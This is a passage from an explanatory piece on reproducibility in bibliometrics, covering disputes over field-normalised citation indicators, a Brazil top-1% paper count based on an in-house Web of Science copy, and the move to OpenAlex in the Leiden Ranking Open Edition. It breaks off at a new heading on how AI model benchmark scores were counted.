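The change made little difference for most countries and universities. Switzerland stayed in first place, moving from 1.43 to 1.47 with all papers included. Ireland dropped from sixth to ninth, but its score fell only from 1.23 to 1.20. The University of Göttingen was an exception. Its score rose from 1.06 to 1.66 because of one 2008 article that had 3,489 citations by the end of that year. Without the newest papers, its score was 1.10.

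A small group's score could change much more. Waltman and colleagues listed the actual and expected citations for each of one chemistry group's 15 papers, so readers can do the calculation themselves. The group had 88 citations where 51.17 were expected, which gives 1.72 by the old method. Averaging each paper's ratio of actual to expected citations gives 3.08. One 1999 paper, with five citations where 0.45 were expected, contributes about 0.74 of that score. Leaving out the newest papers does not help here, because it removes only an uncited paper from 2000 and raises the score to 3.30.

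*Averages of ratios compared to ratios of averages* (Egghe, 2012) proved that, under reasonable conditions, the relative difference between the two methods stays within limits that shrink as the number of papers grows, which fits the pattern in the table. *Averages of ratios vs. ratios of averages* (Larivière and Gingras, 2011) compared the methods on 8.2 million Web of Science papers and found that their results were strongly related but significantly different, though even trivial differences can be significant in a set that large. The differences were bigger for departments, institutions and countries with low scores. This gives some support to the critics' suspicion about low-ranked scientists, although CWTS had not seen the pattern among individuals at the AMC.

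### What required the expected values

Critics needed only the formula to object to the weighting and the reversed rankings. *Critical rationalism and the search for standard (field-normalized) indicators in bibliometrics* (2018) makes the general point that researchers can test an indicator's mathematical properties without the access to citation databases that empirical studies need. To show that the old average had misjudged a particular AMC scientist on the crown indicator itself, the critics would have needed the expected values for fields, which they did not have. They also lacked the seven scientists' scores on the new indicator.

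Their complaint about subject categories had the same problem. Anyone could see that the Web of Science put the journal *Circulation* in three categories and the *American Journal of Cardiology* in only one. To show that this distorted the scores, the critics would have had to recalculate the expected values with better categories. Moed replied that overlapping categories cause errors only if their citation rates differ, which the critics had not shown.

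Outsiders with a full list of field averages would still have needed CWTS's rule for papers in more than one field to calculate the indicator. For example, a paper with five citations might belong to two fields where 3 and 7 citations are expected. The ordinary average is 5, which gives the paper a ratio of actual to expected citations of 1. Waltman and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/3 + 1/7) = 4.2, which gives a ratio of 1.19, because it makes the MNCS for all the world's papers exactly 1.

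Opthof and Leydesdorff complained that CWTS's customers usually received only averages. Van Raan and colleagues replied that customers could always get the raw data, and Moed added that researchers under evaluation could check the data collected about their work. Both statements may be true, but a critic who was neither a customer nor under evaluation could not check the data through either arrangement.

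A second dispute shows that a small published sample can mislead. Opthof and Leydesdorff (2011), in *Citation analysis cannot legitimate the strategic selection of excellence*, asked whether the old crown indicator agreed with expert reviewers' ratings of Dutch chemistry groups. CWTS had studied 147 groups but published individual scores for only 12. Across those 12, Opthof and Leydesdorff found a correlation of 0.16 and concluded that the indicator had not been validated. With only 12 groups, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

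*On the correlation between bibliometric indicators and peer review* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2011) used all 147 groups and found a rank correlation of 0.45 between citation scores and reviewers' ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.57. Groups rated satisfactory, good and excellent had mean scores of 1.02, 1.55 and 1.99. The reviewers had seen the indicators before rating the groups, which may have increased the agreement. CWTS posted each group's citation score and rating online, so anyone could rerun the correlation, but recomputing the citation scores still required the expected values.

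## Brazil's most-cited papers: a count that needed an in-house version of Web of Science

In their dispute with CWTS, Opthof and Leydesdorff had complained that outsiders could not calculate the expected citations for a whole field. Five years later, Leydesdorff faced a similar complaint about a study he had co-authored, which counted Brazil's most-cited papers. Carlos Vílchez-Román tried to repeat the count but could not without a version of the Web of Science kept in Munich.

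### The count and the database behind it

In *BRICS countries and scientific excellence*, Bornmann, Wagner and Leydesdorff (2014) asked whether Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa were catching up with the leading scientific countries. In March 2014 they took their data from a version of the Web of Science that the Max Planck Digital Library (MPDL) compiles and maintains. The library belongs to the Max Planck Society, the German research organisation where Bornmann works. The data covered articles, reviews and letters from 1990 to 2010.

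The study ranked each paper against others of the same subject category, year and document type, and turned the rank into a percentile:

percentile = 100 × (rank − 0.5) / number of papers in the set

The least-cited paper has rank 1. A paper with a percentile of at least 99 counted as one of the world's top 1%. In a set of 200 papers, the three most-cited have percentiles of 99.75, 99.25 and 98.75, so only the first two qualify. In a set of fewer than 50, even the most-cited paper is below 99.

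Of Brazil's 285,423 papers, 1,309 were in the top 1%. That share, 0.46%, is a little under half the world average. Switzerland came first with 1.9%, while the United States had 1.6%, China 0.7% and Russia 0.3%. The study used full counting, so an article by Brazilian and American authors counted once for each country.

### What the public website could reproduce

Vílchez-Román told the authors in August 2015 that he had tried to replicate the figure of 1,309. He also wrote to the journal, criticising them for using data that nobody could reproduce without the MPDL's version. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2015), in *Replicability and the public/private divide*, replied that they agreed with the norm of replicability, and tried a similar calculation on the Web of Science website. They chose the year 2012 and left out reviews and letters. On 10 September 2015 they went through these steps:

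1. A search for all articles from 2012 found 1,320,618 records.
2. Sorting them by citations showed that the top 1%, about 13,206 articles, had at least 53 citations each.
3. Of all the articles, 36,927 (2.80%) had at least one address in Brazil.
4. Of the Brazilian articles, 195 had at least 53 citations.

The result is 195 / 36,927, or 0.53%. This is the share of Brazil's own articles that reached the threshold, but the authors called it a share of the world's articles. They made the same mistake with the original figure of 0.5%. The 195 articles make up about 1.5% of the world's top 1%.

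The new percentage is close to the old one but does not replicate it. The 195 articles are from 2012, which is outside the study's period, so none of them could have been among the 1,309 papers. The calculation also applies the same threshold to every field. Still, it suggests that by this cruder method too, Brazil's share of highly cited papers was about half the world average, which weakly supports the study's conclusion.

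### Why the category results do not add up

To normalise by field, an outsider would have to repeat the search for each of about 250 subject categories. Over 21 years and three document types, that makes up to 15,750 separate rankings (250 × 21 × 3). The paper gives a result for one category, plant sciences, and puts Brazil's contribution there at 1.58%. With enough time, an outsider could do the rest, but could not simply add up the results.

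Each paper inherits all of its journal's categories, and according to the authors, most journals have more than one. The overlap is smaller among papers. In *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact*, Bornmann and Williams (2020) used the Max Planck database for articles from 2000 to 2005 and found that 58.49% had only one category, while the rest had two to six. Counting each article once in each of its categories raised the total by 58%, from 4,416,554 to 6,973,937.

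Suppose Brazil has three papers with these percentiles:

| Paper | Plant sciences | Ecology |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5 | – |
| B | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| C | 99.4 | 97.0 |

All three papers are in the top 1% of plant sciences, and B is also in the top 1% of ecology. Adding the two categories gives Brazil four top papers, although it has published only three. The total number of papers is also wrong, because the two categories together contain five entries.

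Fractional counting can also divide a paper among its categories, with weights that add up to one. Paper A has a weight of 1 in plant sciences, while B and C have a weight of 1/2 in each of their categories. B contributes 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 top paper, and C contributes 1/2 because it reaches the top 1% in only one of its categories. Brazil then has 2.5 top papers out of three, and no paper counts more than once. The same weighting has to apply to the rest of the world's papers, or the comparison would still be uneven.

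Dividing papers equally is only one way to prevent double counting:

| Rule for papers in several categories | A | B | C | Brazil's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the categories | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Divide the paper equally among its categories | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Use the paper's best category | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average the paper's percentiles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average them, weighted by category size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

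Paper C has an average percentile of (99.4 + 97.0) / 2 = 98.2, which is too low to qualify. If plant sciences had 9,000 papers and ecology 1,000, the average weighted by field size would be 0.9 × 99.4 + 0.1 × 97.0 = 99.16, and C would qualify.

Analysts use all four of the rules that avoid double counting. *How well does I3 perform for impact measurement* (2019) uses fractional counting, following a method that Waltman and others published in 2011. Clarivate's *InCites Indicators Handbook* (2018) gives the best-category rule for percentiles in InCites, the company's commercial analysis tool. The Brazil study averaged the percentiles. Bornmann and Williams prefer to weight the percentiles by category size, because outperforming half of 3,000 papers means more than outperforming half of ten. The best-category rule can never give a lower total than the averaging rule, because any paper whose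 average percentile reaches 99 must reach 99 in at least one category.

The choice matters less for comparisons. Bornmann (2014), in *Assigning publications to multiple subject categories for bibliometric analysis*, compared three research institutions using each paper's best, worst, mean and median percentile. The differences between the institutions stayed very similar, but the scores themselves changed. A reader with InCites might therefore confirm that Switzerland was well ahead of Brazil without reproducing the figure of 1,309.

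Ties at the threshold cause another, smaller difference. Bornmann and Williams give an example with 100 papers, of which five have 20 citations, 20 have 10 and the rest have one. The top 10% is ten papers, so only five of the 20 tied papers fit. One solution is to count each of them as 5/20 = 0.25 of a top paper. In the 2012 calculation, Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann counted every Brazilian article with exactly 53 citations in full, even if the tie extended past the top 1%.

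The original study described most of its choices, including the percentile formula and the averaging of categories. It mentioned a three-year window as the reason for stopping at 2010, but left unclear whether citations after the third year also counted. One sentence could have clarified this. The data were a larger obstacle to direct reproducibility, since an outsider would need the records as they stood in March 2014 and a program to rank them.

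### The argument about "quasi-firms"

Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann thought the difficulty had causes beyond their own study. Their argument has five steps:

1. A field-normalised count needs a rule for papers in several categories. The MPDL, CWTS and InCites each use a different one.
2. As these procedures become routine, professional centres produce results that nobody can reproduce without their in-house databases.
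3. The algorithms and name lists are the centres' intellectual capital. The centres act as "quasi-firms" and do not give them away.
4. The centres compete to sell policy reports and management tools, and their academic papers make those products look credible. This widens the gap between researchers with access and those without.
5. Professional standards are expensive to meet, so research becomes concentrated in a few leading centres. These can be small, like SciTech Strategies, which had three researchers, because the advantage comes from investment in knowledge.

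They concluded that it may be necessary to redefine "replicability", along with other norms of science, but they did not propose a new definition.

Leydesdorff and Bornmann later wrote about this dependence with Wouters, a colleague from CWTS, in *Professional and citizen bibliometrics* (2016). They point out that the managers and scientists being evaluated need a specialist to calculate the more advanced indicators, and may not be able to follow the result. Some then turn to free sources such as Google Scholar, which are easier to use but contain more errors.

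Their example of Carnegie Mellon University supports the second step of the argument. In the 2013 Leiden Ranking, 18.7% of the university's papers were among the top 10% in their fields, compared with 14.3% in the 2016 edition. Between the two editions, CWTS had replaced the roughly 250 subject categories with its own smaller fields. When it recalculated the 2013 figure with the 2016 method, it got 15.5%. The change of method therefore accounted for 3.2 of the 4.4 percentage points lost, and changes in the university's papers and citations for only 1.2. Readers could not have separated the two effects using only the two published editions, but CWTS could, and it published the recalculated figures.

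#### Objections

Access to the data was unequal long before any centre cleaned it. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann themselves noted that the Web of Science also requires a subscription, and asked whether the situation was more than further professionalisation of the field. Waltman and colleagues later made the similar point that website access is often enough for a case study, but large studies need bulk data that many researchers cannot afford. Vílchez-Román could have faced that barrier even if the MPDL had done nothing to the records. In-house processing adds another barrier, because the raw records lack a centre's corrections and classifications.

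The third step explains only part of the secrecy. Some centres kept their methods private to protect an advantage, as Olensky and colleagues found with citation-matching programs. But the Brazil study disclosed in one sentence its rule for papers in several categories. The records came from Thomson Reuters, and a change in its licence could make them easier to share even if the centres kept competing.

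The five steps also don't fully support the conclusion. They explain why centres withhold material, but not why other scientists should lower their standards. Journals could equally ask the centres to disclose more. If the licence allowed it, a list of the 1,309 papers would have let any subscriber look up their addresses and citations and find papers that did not belong, though not papers that the study had wrongly left out. Bornmann's employer ran one of the centres, so the authors were not neutral about how much a centre should have to disclose.

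### Does in-house cleaning improve the numbers?

The authors first asked whether the problem was only one of automation, or whether in-house processing "adds analytical value". For Brazil, the problem seems to have been mostly automation. Papers give the author's country in the address, so the website could find the Brazilian ones without special cleaning. Institutions are harder to identify because their names vary so much, and two studies have measured the effect.

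#### German institutions against a reference standard

In *Comparing institutional-level bibliometric research performance indicator values*, Donner, Rimmert and van Eck (2020) tested three ways of finding an institution's papers without relying on a specialist centre. They compared each with a German system that uses about 45,000 text patterns to match addresses to institutions. Their sample was 445 German institutions, each with at least 50 articles and reviews between 1995 and 2017.

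One method used the Web of Science's own grouping of name variants. Another was to search the Web of Science for each institution's most common name, as an informed user might. The last used the institution identifiers in Scopus, a rival database owned by Elsevier. In the table, precision is the share of the papers found that belonged to the institution, and recall is the share of the institution's papers that the method found. Both are averages weighted by the institutions' output. The last three rows give the share of institutions whose result was within 5% of the reference value.

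| | Web of Science grouping | Name search | Scopus identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions covered, out of 445 | 91 | 445 | 376 |
| Precision | 95% | 61% | 96% |
| Recall | 93% | 74% | 86% |
| Number of papers within 5% | 40.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% |
| Mean normalised citation score within 5% | 85.7% | 52.0% | 66.5% |
| Share of papers in the top 10% within 5% | 100% | 13.7% | 68.1% |

The name search gave half of the institutions a paper count that was wrong by more than 52%. Only 8% of the papers it found for the Max Planck Institute for Biology belonged there, probably because the search also accepted longer names that began the same way. The Web of Science grouping was much more accurate where it was available, especially for averages and shares, which hardly change when a few papers are missing if those papers resemble the rest. It covered none of the 86 Max Planck institutes in the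 sample. Clarivate told the researchers that the Max Planck Society had asked to appear as a single organisation.

Cleaning therefore makes a big difference to a count of papers and to any result for a small institute, but much less to a large university's share of highly cited papers. The reference system also has errors, but they are small by comparison. A hand check of 1,000 Web of Science assignments found 984 correct, and Donner and colleagues estimated that the system found 97.7% of the relevant addresses.

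Two of the three researchers had an interest in the outcome, because Donner used the German system in commercial projects and van Eck's employer, CWTS, did the same with its own system. They disclosed this, but their licence did not allow them to publish the data. Other researchers would need the licensed records and the German system to recompute the table.

#### Spanish universities, counted again

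Comparing two specialist centres shows how much their cleaning can differ. Mendez-Vasquez and Suñen-Pinyol, in *Reproducibility, consensus and reliability in bibliometrics*, worked at a research foundation in Barcelona and had a Web of Science extract of all papers with a Spanish address. They assigned the addresses to universities by hand until precision was above 97%. Then they counted each university's papers using the same years, languages and document types as two published rankings. They compared 16 universities with the Leiden Ranking 2011/2012 and 20 with a ranking by SCImago, a Spanish research group. These are six of the results:

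| University | Leiden Ranking | Recount for Leiden | SCImago | Recount for SCImago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 7,672 | 11,804 | 15,290 | 16,222 |
| Autonomous, Barcelona | 5,992 | 9,319 | 13,262 | 13,200 |
| Polytechnic, Madrid | 2,323 | 8,813 | 7,458 | 11,096 |
| Granada | 3,966 | 5,918 | 9,128 | 8,117 |
| Seville | 3,848 | 4,909 | 7,933 | 6,366 |
| Polytechnic, Catalonia | 3,067 | 4,900 | 11,068 | 6,502 |

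The recount found an average of 2,165 more papers per university than the Leiden Ranking and 659 fewer than SCImago. It agreed more closely with both on the order of the universities. Its rank correlation was 0.860 with SCImago and 0.785 with Leiden, and the Leiden figure rose to 0.975 without one outlier, apparently the Polytechnic University of Madrid.

Mistakes in matching names cannot explain most of the gap with Leiden. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012) gives CWTS's estimate that it generally missed no more than 5% of a university's papers, but the recount was at least 28% higher for every university in the published table. A more likely cause is fractional counting, which here divides credit for a shared paper among universities. Mendez-Vasquez and Suñen-Pinyol did not say whether they used the Leiden Ranking's full or fractional counts. If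 a university has 100 papers and shares half of them equally with one other university, its fractional count is 50 + 50 × 0.5 = 75. A full recount would be 33% higher even if both centres had identified the same papers.

The recount gave the Polytechnic University of Madrid almost four times as many papers as Leiden did and 49% more than SCImago did, a difference that needs further explanation. The Barcelona team also counted papers whose addresses named only a faculty or technical school, which may have raised this university's count more than others'. The team may also have credited the university with other institutions' papers.

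Mendez-Vasquez and Suñen-Pinyol thought local knowledge was important too, since SCImago found more papers than they did for nearby universities in Granada and Seville. Their figures only partly support this. They found more papers than SCImago for the University of Barcelona, but slightly fewer for the city's Autonomous University and 4,566 fewer for the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, also in Barcelona. SCImago used Scopus and the recount used the Web of Science, so differences in coverage could account for some of these gaps. SCImago had not documented how it assigned papers to universities, so the Barcelona team could not tell how much of the difference came from the cleaning.

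## Repairs in bibliometrics: shared access to licensed data and a ranking rebuilt on open data

Vílchez-Román could not repeat the Brazil count because he lacked both the licensed records and the Max Planck library's processing of them. One remedy is to let more researchers work on the same processed copy of the licensed data, as public research institutions in Germany do. Another is to use open data instead. In January 2024, CWTS released a version of the Leiden Ranking that uses only open data and published the code behind it.

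### A shared copy of the licensed databases

The German Competence Network for Bibliometrics (Kompetenznetzwerk Bibliometrie) has had federal funding since 2008. Its *About KB* lists the Max Planck Society, represented by its digital library, as a member. FIZ Karlsruhe, an institute that runs research databases, loads the suppliers' records into a common format, and staff correct errors and standardise journal and country names. To assign German addresses to institutions, a team at Bielefeld University uses the system that Donner and colleagues used as their reference standard. Members can all start from the same cleaned data instead of each cleaning their own.

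The network produces a new version of each database four times a year and archives the old ones, according to its *Research* page. Each version has a dated name, such as `wos_b_202304` for the Web of Science in April 2023. A member can therefore check a colleague's count by running the same query on the same records, which the public website does not allow. Members still use old versions. FIZ Karlsruhe's *Statusbericht zur KB-Konsortialversammlung am 03.11.2025* (2025) lists 8,074 accesses to the April 2023 version in its latest yearly statistics.

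The network also publishes reports that compare successive versions. *Quality assurance at the macro level* (Stephen, Stahlschmidt and Donner, 2022) compared the 2021 version of the Web of Science with the one from April 2022. The newer version had 176,197 items published in 2020 that the older one lacked. Additions are normal because most databases take time to add recent papers, but 92,593 items from 2020 had also disappeared.

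Some field averages also changed a lot. In the older version, condensed-matter physics articles from 2018 averaged 12.3 citations in their first three years. In the newer version, articles from 2019 averaged 3.9. A paper with eight citations would score 0.65 against the first average and 2.05 against the second. Citation habits do not change that much in a year, so the data or the classification probably changed. The report is meant to flag such jumps and does not explain them. The network warns in its *Working Reports* that the jumps can come from its own loading and analysis as well as from the supplier.

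Only publicly financed research institutions in Germany can join. According to the network's *Q&A Membership*, membership is free, but using Scopus requires a subsidised payment to Elsevier, except for pure research projects with up to two users per institution. People who don't work at an eligible institution cannot take part directly, so a foreign researcher who doubts a result from the network's licensed data is no better off than Vílchez-Román was.

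Even within Germany, the licensed data reached fewer institutions than the open data did. In November 2025, FIZ Karlsruhe counted 131 OpenAlex accounts at 21 institutions, 95 Scopus accounts at 16, and 70 accounts with full Web of Science access at 7. *OPENKB*, a project description from Göttingen's university library (SUB Göttingen), says the reason for moving to open data was that high licence costs and restrictive access conditions had undermined the network's impact. The network's *Network* page now offers members OpenAlex and Scopus but not the Web of Science. The network's current funding ends in 2028.

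For most of the network's history, outsiders also had no description of how it processed its data. *The Data Infrastructure of the German Kompetenznetzwerk Bibliometrie* (2024) documented the database format, loading steps and quality checks, and attributed the delay in publishing this information to the earlier focus on commercial data. Outsiders now have the missing processing details, but they still need the licensed records to reproduce results.

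### Remote laboratories

In a remote laboratory, researchers run their code on the host's computers and can take away the results but not the records. Elsevier set up ICSR Lab and Indiana University set up CADRE to give researchers this kind of access to citation data. The arrangement resembles that of embedded evaluators, who test AI models inside a developer's systems.

A laboratory of this kind could have let Vílchez-Román rank Brazil's papers himself if the host had admitted him and had kept the records as they stood in March 2014. The host decides whom to admit and which records to keep. Elsevier is both the host and the seller of Scopus, so a researcher who suspects an error in the database has to ask Elsevier for permission to check it.

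### What CWTS adds to the Web of Science

The original Leiden Ranking, which CWTS now calls the Traditional Edition, still uses Web of Science records. CWTS's *Data* (2025) lists what its staff add to these records. They match citations and assign papers to universities, which takes the most effort. They also place addresses on a map, identify papers written by companies, label open-access papers, and work out which papers are by the same author.

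CWTS has published on several of these methods, but its agreement with Clarivate does not allow it to show individual papers. Van Eck (2024) reports in *Launch of the CWTS Leiden Ranking Open Edition 2024* that universities often ask for the list of their highly cited papers, which CWTS cannot give them from the Web of Science. A university that suspects CWTS has missed some of its papers cannot check. Van Eck, one of the two people responsible for the ranking, writes that to a large extent it "presents black-box statistics".

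### The ranking rebuilt on OpenAlex

The non-profit OurResearch launched OpenAlex in January 2022 as a successor to Microsoft's discontinued academic database. OpenAlex collects records from publishers' websites, the medical database PubMed, and Crossref, where publishers register their papers. Anyone can download the whole database, which makes it close to the public source that the Rockefeller editors called for in 2007.

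CWTS worked with OurResearch and two other open-data groups to reproduce its 2023 ranking as closely as possible. CWTS's *Introducing the Leiden Ranking Open Edition* describes the steps:

1. They took the OpenAlex snapshot of 21 November 2023 and selected core publications, using criteria similar to those of the traditional ranking.
2. An algorithm sorted the publications into a new set of research areas.
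3. CWTS matched its own list of 1,411 universities and their affiliated organisations to identifiers in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of research organisations.
4. OpenAlex gives ROR identifiers for authors' addresses, and these linked each paper to its universities.
5. They calculated the same indicators as before, apart from those on gender. Guessing an author's gender requires a first name, and OpenAlex does not separate first names from surnames.

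They put the data in the public domain and released the code under an open licence. People outside CWTS can now repeat the calculation from the same records, which they could not do with the traditional ranking. This still takes some skill because the code is mostly database scripts that CWTS ran on Microsoft SQL Server, a commercial product.

The third step still depends on CWTS's judgement. ROR supplies some of the links between universities and hospitals, but CWTS maintains the registry that the ranking uses. An outsider who thinks Harvard should get credit for every paper from Massachusetts General Hospital can now edit the link, rerun the code and see how far Harvard moves in the ranking.

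The next two editions added more:

| Edition | Released | Universities, open | Universities, traditional | Main change to the Open Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2024 | 1,411 | 1,411 | First version on OpenAlex |
| 2024 | October 2024 | 1,506 | 1,506 | Website lists the papers behind each figure |
| 2025 | October 2025 | 2,831 | 1,594 | Adds papers from national and regional journals |

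Van Eck uses Delft University of Technology to demonstrate the 2024 change. In the social sciences and humanities, 6.1% of its papers from 2019 to 2022 were among the top 5% in their field. Clicking on this percentage brings up the 249 papers behind it. The most-cited one had 622 citations, but it also belonged to another main field, and only one of its 35 authors was at Delft. Its weight was therefore 1/2 × 1/35, or about 0.014. Removing it would barely change Delft's score, which a reader of the traditional ranking could not find out.

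The 2025 change matters most outside Europe and North America. *The CWTS Leiden Ranking 2025* (CWTS, 2025) lists 48,926 core publications for the University of São Paulo from 2020 to 2023, and 68,889 when other journals are included, so the older rule left out 29% of the total. Almost a fifth of the university's publications were in Portuguese. The wider coverage still has gaps. CWTS says Chinese universities appear to publish very little in national journals only because of how OpenAlex covers Chinese-language journals.

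In January 2024, CWTS expected the Open Edition to be ready to replace the traditional one within one or two years. CWTS was still releasing both editions in October 2025.

### How far open and licensed data agree

CWTS describes the correlations between its two editions as "quite strong" and lets readers compare the editions on an interactive dashboard, but its announcements give no coefficients. Some universities' results differ a lot between the editions, partly because the editions start from different sets of core publications. Mistakes in assigning papers to universities are another reason, and Van Eck mentions a CWTS analysis that found them substantially more likely in the Open Edition.

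Country totals are easier to get right, because a paper assigned to the wrong German university still counts for Germany. Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses*, found that OpenAlex contained what Scopus did and more, and could replace it for some purposes, particularly comparing countries. They did the study with the OpenAlex team.

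*Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) has the best recent figures for institutions. It starts with 2,032 leading journals and the years 2020 to 2025. OpenAlex had more items than Scopus for 81% of the journals. For *Cancer Research*, OpenAlex had 48,362 items and Scopus had 2,562. Such large gaps arise partly because OpenAlex includes conference abstracts that Scopus leaves out.

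To separate missing addresses from missing papers, they kept only the 639 journals where the two totals were within about 5% of each other. They then counted the papers of 200 German institutions in these journals. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers, but the order of the institutions was almost the same (rank correlation 0.993).

| Institution | OpenAlex | Scopus | Difference |
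|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bonn | 4,822 | 5,732 | −16% |
| University of Jena | 2,226 | 3,322 | −33% |
| DESY (particle physics) | 3,230 | 3,030 | +7% |
| University of Koblenz | 134 | 69 | +94% |
| Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology | 0 | 159 | −100% |

The correlation is so high partly because the institutions differ greatly in size. Jena can lose a third of its papers and still rank far above Koblenz. But if a funder paid universities for each paper in these journals, Jena would receive a third less under OpenAlex's count. Lovakov and Sterligov therefore consider OpenAlex suitable for comparing institutions but not yet for evaluations that rely on absolute counts.

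They probably understate the problem, as they suspect, because leading journals tend to have better records than other journals. They also counted papers rather than citations, so their figures don't show how well the Leiden Ranking's citation scores would agree.

#### Why the counts differ

Lovakov and Sterligov examined 67 institution-journal pairs for which Scopus and OpenAlex had very different paper counts. Scopus credited the institutions with 4,645 papers that OpenAlex did not. For 34% of these papers, OpenAlex listed what was probably the same author but without that affiliation. For another 23%, it had no address text for any author. OpenAlex had the institution's name in an author's address but failed to assign the paper in only two cases. Better name-matching software would therefore not help much here, because the institution's name was usually missing from OpenAlex's data.

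Other differences came from definitions. The registry listed a physics research cluster under both the University of Würzburg and Dresden's technical university, so OpenAlex could credit Würzburg with a paper that named only Dresden. OpenAlex also generally dates a paper by the year it first appeared online, while Scopus uses the year of the journal issue. In the 67 combinations, OpenAlex credited institutions with 1,645 papers that Scopus did not. Scopus dated 574 of these to 2026, after the study's period.

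Scopus was sometimes wrong too. One physicist's paper gave only an address in Antwerp. OpenAlex placed the physicist in Minsk, while Scopus listed Antwerp but added the German laboratory DESY, which the paper did not mention. The 67 combinations were extreme cases, so these shares are not error rates for either database.

### Open records that keep changing

Publishers decide which details they send to Crossref. Elsevier and Springer Nature do not send authors' affiliations, so OpenAlex has to collect many of them from web pages. OpenAlex is a free competitor to Scopus, which Elsevier owns, and its completeness depends partly on information that Elsevier does not deposit.

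In November 2025, OpenAlex moved to a new system called Walden, and many affiliations disappeared from its records. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) compared snapshots from before and after the move for 13.5 million articles. The share of 2023 articles with a listed institution fell from 95% to 84%, and only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles still had one. Jahn, who runs a dashboard at Göttingen that tracks open-access publishing, warned its users not to rely on the figures from 2024 onwards.

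OpenAlex's classifications can change even when the number of papers barely changes. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found 1% more journal articles from 2018 to 2024 in the February 2026 snapshot than in the September 2025 one. But the number labelled "diamond" open access, which is free for both readers and authors, rose from 2.5 million to 8.9 million. The number labelled "gold", which covers articles in other fully open journals, fell by 42%. Anyone tracking a university's publishing across the two snapshots could see a big shift that its researchers didn't cause.

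OpenAlex improved its matching of affiliations in August and September 2026. Lovakov and Sterligov collected their data in October and found that the gap between OpenAlex and Scopus had narrowed markedly for recent years. OpenAlex advised anyone with a copy of the database to "reload it in full". Users still need the old copy to reproduce earlier results, but they can share it because the data are open, whereas a Web of Science licence would prevent them from sharing a copy.

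Lovakov and Sterligov posted their own data and code. Both databases offer free access for rerunning the comparison, but Lovakov and Sterligov point out that a rerun will not give identical numbers because the records change constantly.

Since 2026, institutions that pay for OpenAlex membership have also been able to change its records by linking papers directly to their own profiles. Like a publisher asking for a correction to an impact factor, a university has more reason to add missing papers than to remove those wrongly attributed to it.

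### Repeating an archaeology study on open data

Marwick (2025) used the Web of Science to ask whether archaeology is closer to the hard or the soft sciences. The study measured features of 9,697 articles in 20 journals, including the number of authors, the length of titles and texts, and the age and variety of references. In *Replication report for Marwick (2025) "Is archaeology a science?"*, Queffelec (2026) tested the study first with Marwick's shared data and code and then with new data from OpenAlex.

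The shared code reproduced the published results, but reading it also revealed mistakes. Marwick's article said that the journals had been chosen by h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a journal has, but the code used impact factors. Two journals without a usable impact factor had displaced two that belonged in the top 25. The measure of variety counted individual references instead of the journals and books they came from.

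For the second test, Queffelec collected 33,395 articles from 25 journals. The main trends held for both archaeology's position among the sciences and its change over time. The study therefore passed a direct check and, for these trends, a conceptual one.

The individual records were much less reliable. OpenAlex listed no references for 4,508 of the articles, or 13%, but the ones Queffelec checked by hand did have references. For 3,665 articles in both databases, OpenAlex listed an average of 63 references and the Web of Science listed 73. Queffelec therefore expected the measure of variety to be much too low.

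The journal *Archaeofauna* ranked second by average citations because of false citations. Each article's PDF contained the volume's table of contents, which OpenAlex treated as a reference list, so every article appeared to cite all the others. *American Antiquity* ranked too low because OpenAlex counted its book reviews as articles, a problem familiar from the impact factor. This gave it an average of 0.83 citations and put it in 41st place. Without the reviews, the average would be 2.33 and the journal would be eighth.

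Unlike the Rockefeller editors, Queffelec could name the journals, show the figures and explain the errors, because no licence prevented it. But the list of top journals changed noticeably between June and December 2025, and Queffelec could not find a reason for some of the changes.

### Who has left the licensed databases

CWTS helped write the Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information, published in April 2024. Its signatories commit to "make openness the default for the research information" they use and produce. More than 80 organisations had signed by October 2024 and more than 120 a year later.

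Several institutions have since cancelled their Web of Science subscriptions. CNRS (2026), France's national research organisation, cut off access in January 2026. Utrecht University did the same, citing the declaration and its open science policy in its *Reminder* to staff. Utrecht also lost access to *Journal Citation Reports*, so its researchers can no longer use the university's subscription to check the division used to calculate an impact factor.

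Others left mainly to save money, and some of them now rely on a different commercial database. The Finnish University of Jyväskylä cited rising prices in *The subscription to the Web of Science database will end* (2025) and recommended two other commercial databases, Scopus and Dimensions. The University of Twente, in *Web of Science licence will end on 31 December 2025* (2025), kept Scopus because it is bigger and more of the university's staff use it. The University of Groningen will leave Web of Science in January 2027, and *Access to Web of Science will end on 31 December 2026* (2026) gives cost and overlap as reasons alongside openness.

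Maastricht University Library made the opposite choice and will drop Scopus in January 2027 because it offers less and less that other sources lack. The Web of Science will remain the main source for the university's own publication records. OpenAlex will replace Scopus as the supplementary source because the library found that OpenAlex had better coverage in every faculty.

A university that cancels its subscription to a citation database may still be judged on that database's data. Hardiman Library's *Beyond Closed Research Metrics* (2026) notes that Scopus supplies the data for 30% of the score in the Times Higher Education world ranking and 20% in the QS ranking. Utrecht, Zurich, Lorraine and Sorbonne universities have stopped taking part in the Times Higher Education ranking because they consider it at odds with openness. Türkiye's Council of Higher Education, by contrast, adopted Scopus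 for monitoring universities from 2026, and its president linked the decision to Turkish universities' rise in global rankings.

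## Which questions and whose answers count: OpenAI's o3 and Claude Fable 5

Reclassifying a journal's contents can raise its impact factor even if its citations stay the same. An AI model's score also depends on which questions count in the denominator, and on how the evaluator treats questions the model never got to answer. Both choices affected the published results of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

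### o3 on 477 of 500 programming tasks

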